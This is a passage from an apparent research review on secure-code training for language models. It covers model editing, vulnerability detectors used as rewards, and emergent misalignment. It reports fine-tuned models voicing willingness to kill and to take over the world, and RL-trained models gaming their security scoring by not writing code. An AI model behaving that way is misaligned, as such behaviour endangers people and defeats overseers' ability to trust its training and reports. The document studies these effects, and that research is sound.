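*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* provides a larger set of results. Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to change its behavior in specific situations. The researchers edited six models with 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from SVEN's nine classes, then used CodeQL to check code for 17 other classes. The two sets of classes shared no CodeQL rules. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over three settings for how randomly the model chooses its tokens. DINM and UltraEdit are editing methods.

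| Model | DINM: secure share, held-out classes | DINM: HumanEval | UltraEdit: secure share, held-out classes | UltraEdit: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +7.0 | −16.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +7.4 | −16.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +0.8 | −2.2 | +7.6 | −13.6 |
| CodeGen-6B | +0.2 | −5.0 | +15.5 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +1.0 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +4.5 | −8.4 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

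All the models with a substantial gain on held-out classes became much worse at programming, so better programming can't explain these gains. The paper suggests that DINM transfers better because it changes neurons linked to broader security concepts. The gains may also come from damaged models writing simpler or incomplete code that compiles and that CodeQL doesn't flag. In the most extreme case, UltraEdit raised CodeGen-6B's secure share on held-out classes from 54.9% to 78.9% at the most random setting, while the model's HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. The held-out tests included no functional tests that could rule out simpler or incomplete code as the cause.

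### Surface patterns

UltraEdit barely changed the programming ability of four models. In those four, it raised the share of secure code on the trained classes by 1 to 6 points and made no real difference on the held-out ones. SafeCoder's results are similar, and both sets of results are what one would expect if the models had learned particular replacements.

Vulnerability detectors, which read a function and decide whether it is vulnerable, show how easily a model can learn the wrong patterns from labelled programs. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on eight data sets and tested them on new code. Their test set, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed ones for each of the 25 weakness classes MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Seven researchers reviewed a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% correct.

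The table shows accuracy for UniXcoder, a small model for analysing code. Half the functions in BenchVul are vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers built their own training set, TitanVul, by having language models check and filter the fixes in seven public collections.

| Training data | Accuracy on the same data set | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
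| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |
| TitanVul with synthetic examples | – | 87.4% |

The detector trained on BigVul seemed to work well until researchers tested it on code from outside that dataset. On BenchVul, it caught 91% of the vulnerable functions, but only because it flagged almost every function, including about 87% of the fixed ones. Part of the problem is that in 94% of BigVul's pairs, the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were identical once the researchers removed spaces and line breaks, so those pairs contained no fix to learn from.

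A detector trained on SafeCoder's data did much better, despite having only about 1,250 pairs to learn from, and was as accurate on new code as on code from the same data set. So a model that learns from labelled programs can transfer well. When Li and colleagues combined all the public data sets, accuracy on BenchVul was 64.7%, lower than with SafeCoder's data alone.

The two TitanVul results probably overstate how well the method works. BenchVul contains only functions whose flaw is visible without the surrounding program, which may be why this detector did better on BenchVul than on its own data. The system that wrote the synthetic training examples also wrote some of BenchVul's examples for rare classes. The researchers removed duplicates, but the two sets may still share a style.

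### What this means for detectors as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a detector is useful only if it passes secure programs more often than insecure ones. When half the programs are vulnerable, the gap between the two pass rates is

gap = 2 × accuracy − 1

The BigVul detector passes 12.6% of secure functions and 8.8% of insecure ones, a gap of about 4 points. A code model trained with this detector as its reward would receive almost the same average score for secure and insecure code. The gap is 43 points for the detector trained on SafeCoder's data and 53 for the one trained on TitanVul's. SecCoderX's judge would have a gap of about 26 points if half its test programs were vulnerable.

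A small gap mostly makes training slower. Consistent errors, like those of SecCoderX's judge, are worse because the code model learns to avoid whatever the detector wrongly flags. Training also changes the model's programs, so they may become less and less like the code the detector was trained on. High accuracy on the detector's own data set is weak evidence that it will judge these changed programs correctly. It would be more useful to have people label a sample of the code model's output at several points during training.

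The detector also limits which classes reinforcement learning can directly improve. If the detector can't recognise missing permission checks, reinforcement learning can't directly reward code for including those checks. Any improvement there would have to come from one of the other routes, such as a general habit of thinking about security.

### Models that learned to write insecure code

The most dramatic case of training on code changing other behaviour comes from training models to write insecure code rather than avoid it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o, for example, said it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. This spread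 from a narrow task to general behaviour is called "emergent misalignment".

The experiment had two controls. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, the effect didn't appear when the models trained on secure code, which rules out code training in general as the cause. It also didn't appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. The context in which the assistant supplied the code mattered too.

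The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked after seeing interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model separately on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as deception, violence and power, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. For a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but described a violent revenge with a gun when it had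 been trained on insecure code.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, scoring 2.4 points lower after insecure code than after secure code. Of the open models, only two did so in both runs:

| Model | Parameters | Drop in score, first run | Drop in score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |

Three other models showed a significant effect in one run but not in the other. Larger models were generally more susceptible, and the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. That size can't be a firm threshold, because the original experiment found one of its strongest effects in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

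The misalignment usually appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint without a significant effect, the affected models had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task on average. Stopping there would have avoided most of the problem, although the significance test could have missed a small effect. Outsiders can't access GPT-4o's checkpoints, but training it with a much lower learning rate shrank the gap from 2.4 points to 0.6 and kept nearly all of the task performance.

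Training on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment outside the training subject, and insecure code seems to be one of the weaker triggers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of prompts from outside the training subject after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, although many of the test sentences were also about harm and safety.

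### Why penalising insecure code is different

All these experiments train the model to imitate insecure code, whereas SafeCoder, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning use it as a negative example. Even if imitating insecure code makes a model broadly worse, there are several reasons to doubt that penalising it would make the model broadly better.

A penalty specifies much less about what a model should write than an example to copy does. A model trained to copy thousands of harmful answers to innocent requests can reduce its loss on all of them by becoming generally more harmful, but a model penalized for writing a 1024-bit key only has to write a different number. Chat models have also usually had a lot of training to behave well, so there may be much more room for their behavior to get worse than to improve.

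The control with educational code supports the same conclusion. If the same kind of flaw causes misalignment in one context but not in another, the effect depends on what the answers imply about the assistant. A training pair that marks a 2048-bit key as better than a 1024-bit key implies very little about the assistant's intentions.

The closest direct evidence isn't encouraging either. Schreiber and Goldstein report that even training on secure code slightly weakened alignment, which can happen with any fine-tuning. But that training imitated secure code without penalising insecure code, so it doesn't show whether adding the penalty would have the same effect.

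Some methods for secure code do train a model to imitate insecure programs. SVEN trains its insecure prefix this way, but the prefix is separate from the model's weights and a developer can delete it. Labeling programs with comments is riskier in principle, because the same weights learn to write both secure and insecure code. An instruction to write vulnerable code may limit the damage as the educational framing did, but He and Vechev tested only the model's coding.

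Reinforcement learning might have a broad, unwanted effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in a scoring procedure, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. In REAL and PurpCode, models trained for security alone learned to exploit the scoring by not writing code. Whether this would affect their behaviour elsewhere is unknown. Taylor and colleagues found that the effect was weak or absent in the smaller Qwen3 models.

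None of the security-training papers discussed here penalises a model for insecure code and then tests it on the kind of unrelated questions that revealed emergent misalignment. Their models have at most about 70 billion parameters, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, even training models of that size to imitate insecure code had no consistent effect. Finding no broad change in such models would therefore be weak evidence about the largest ones.
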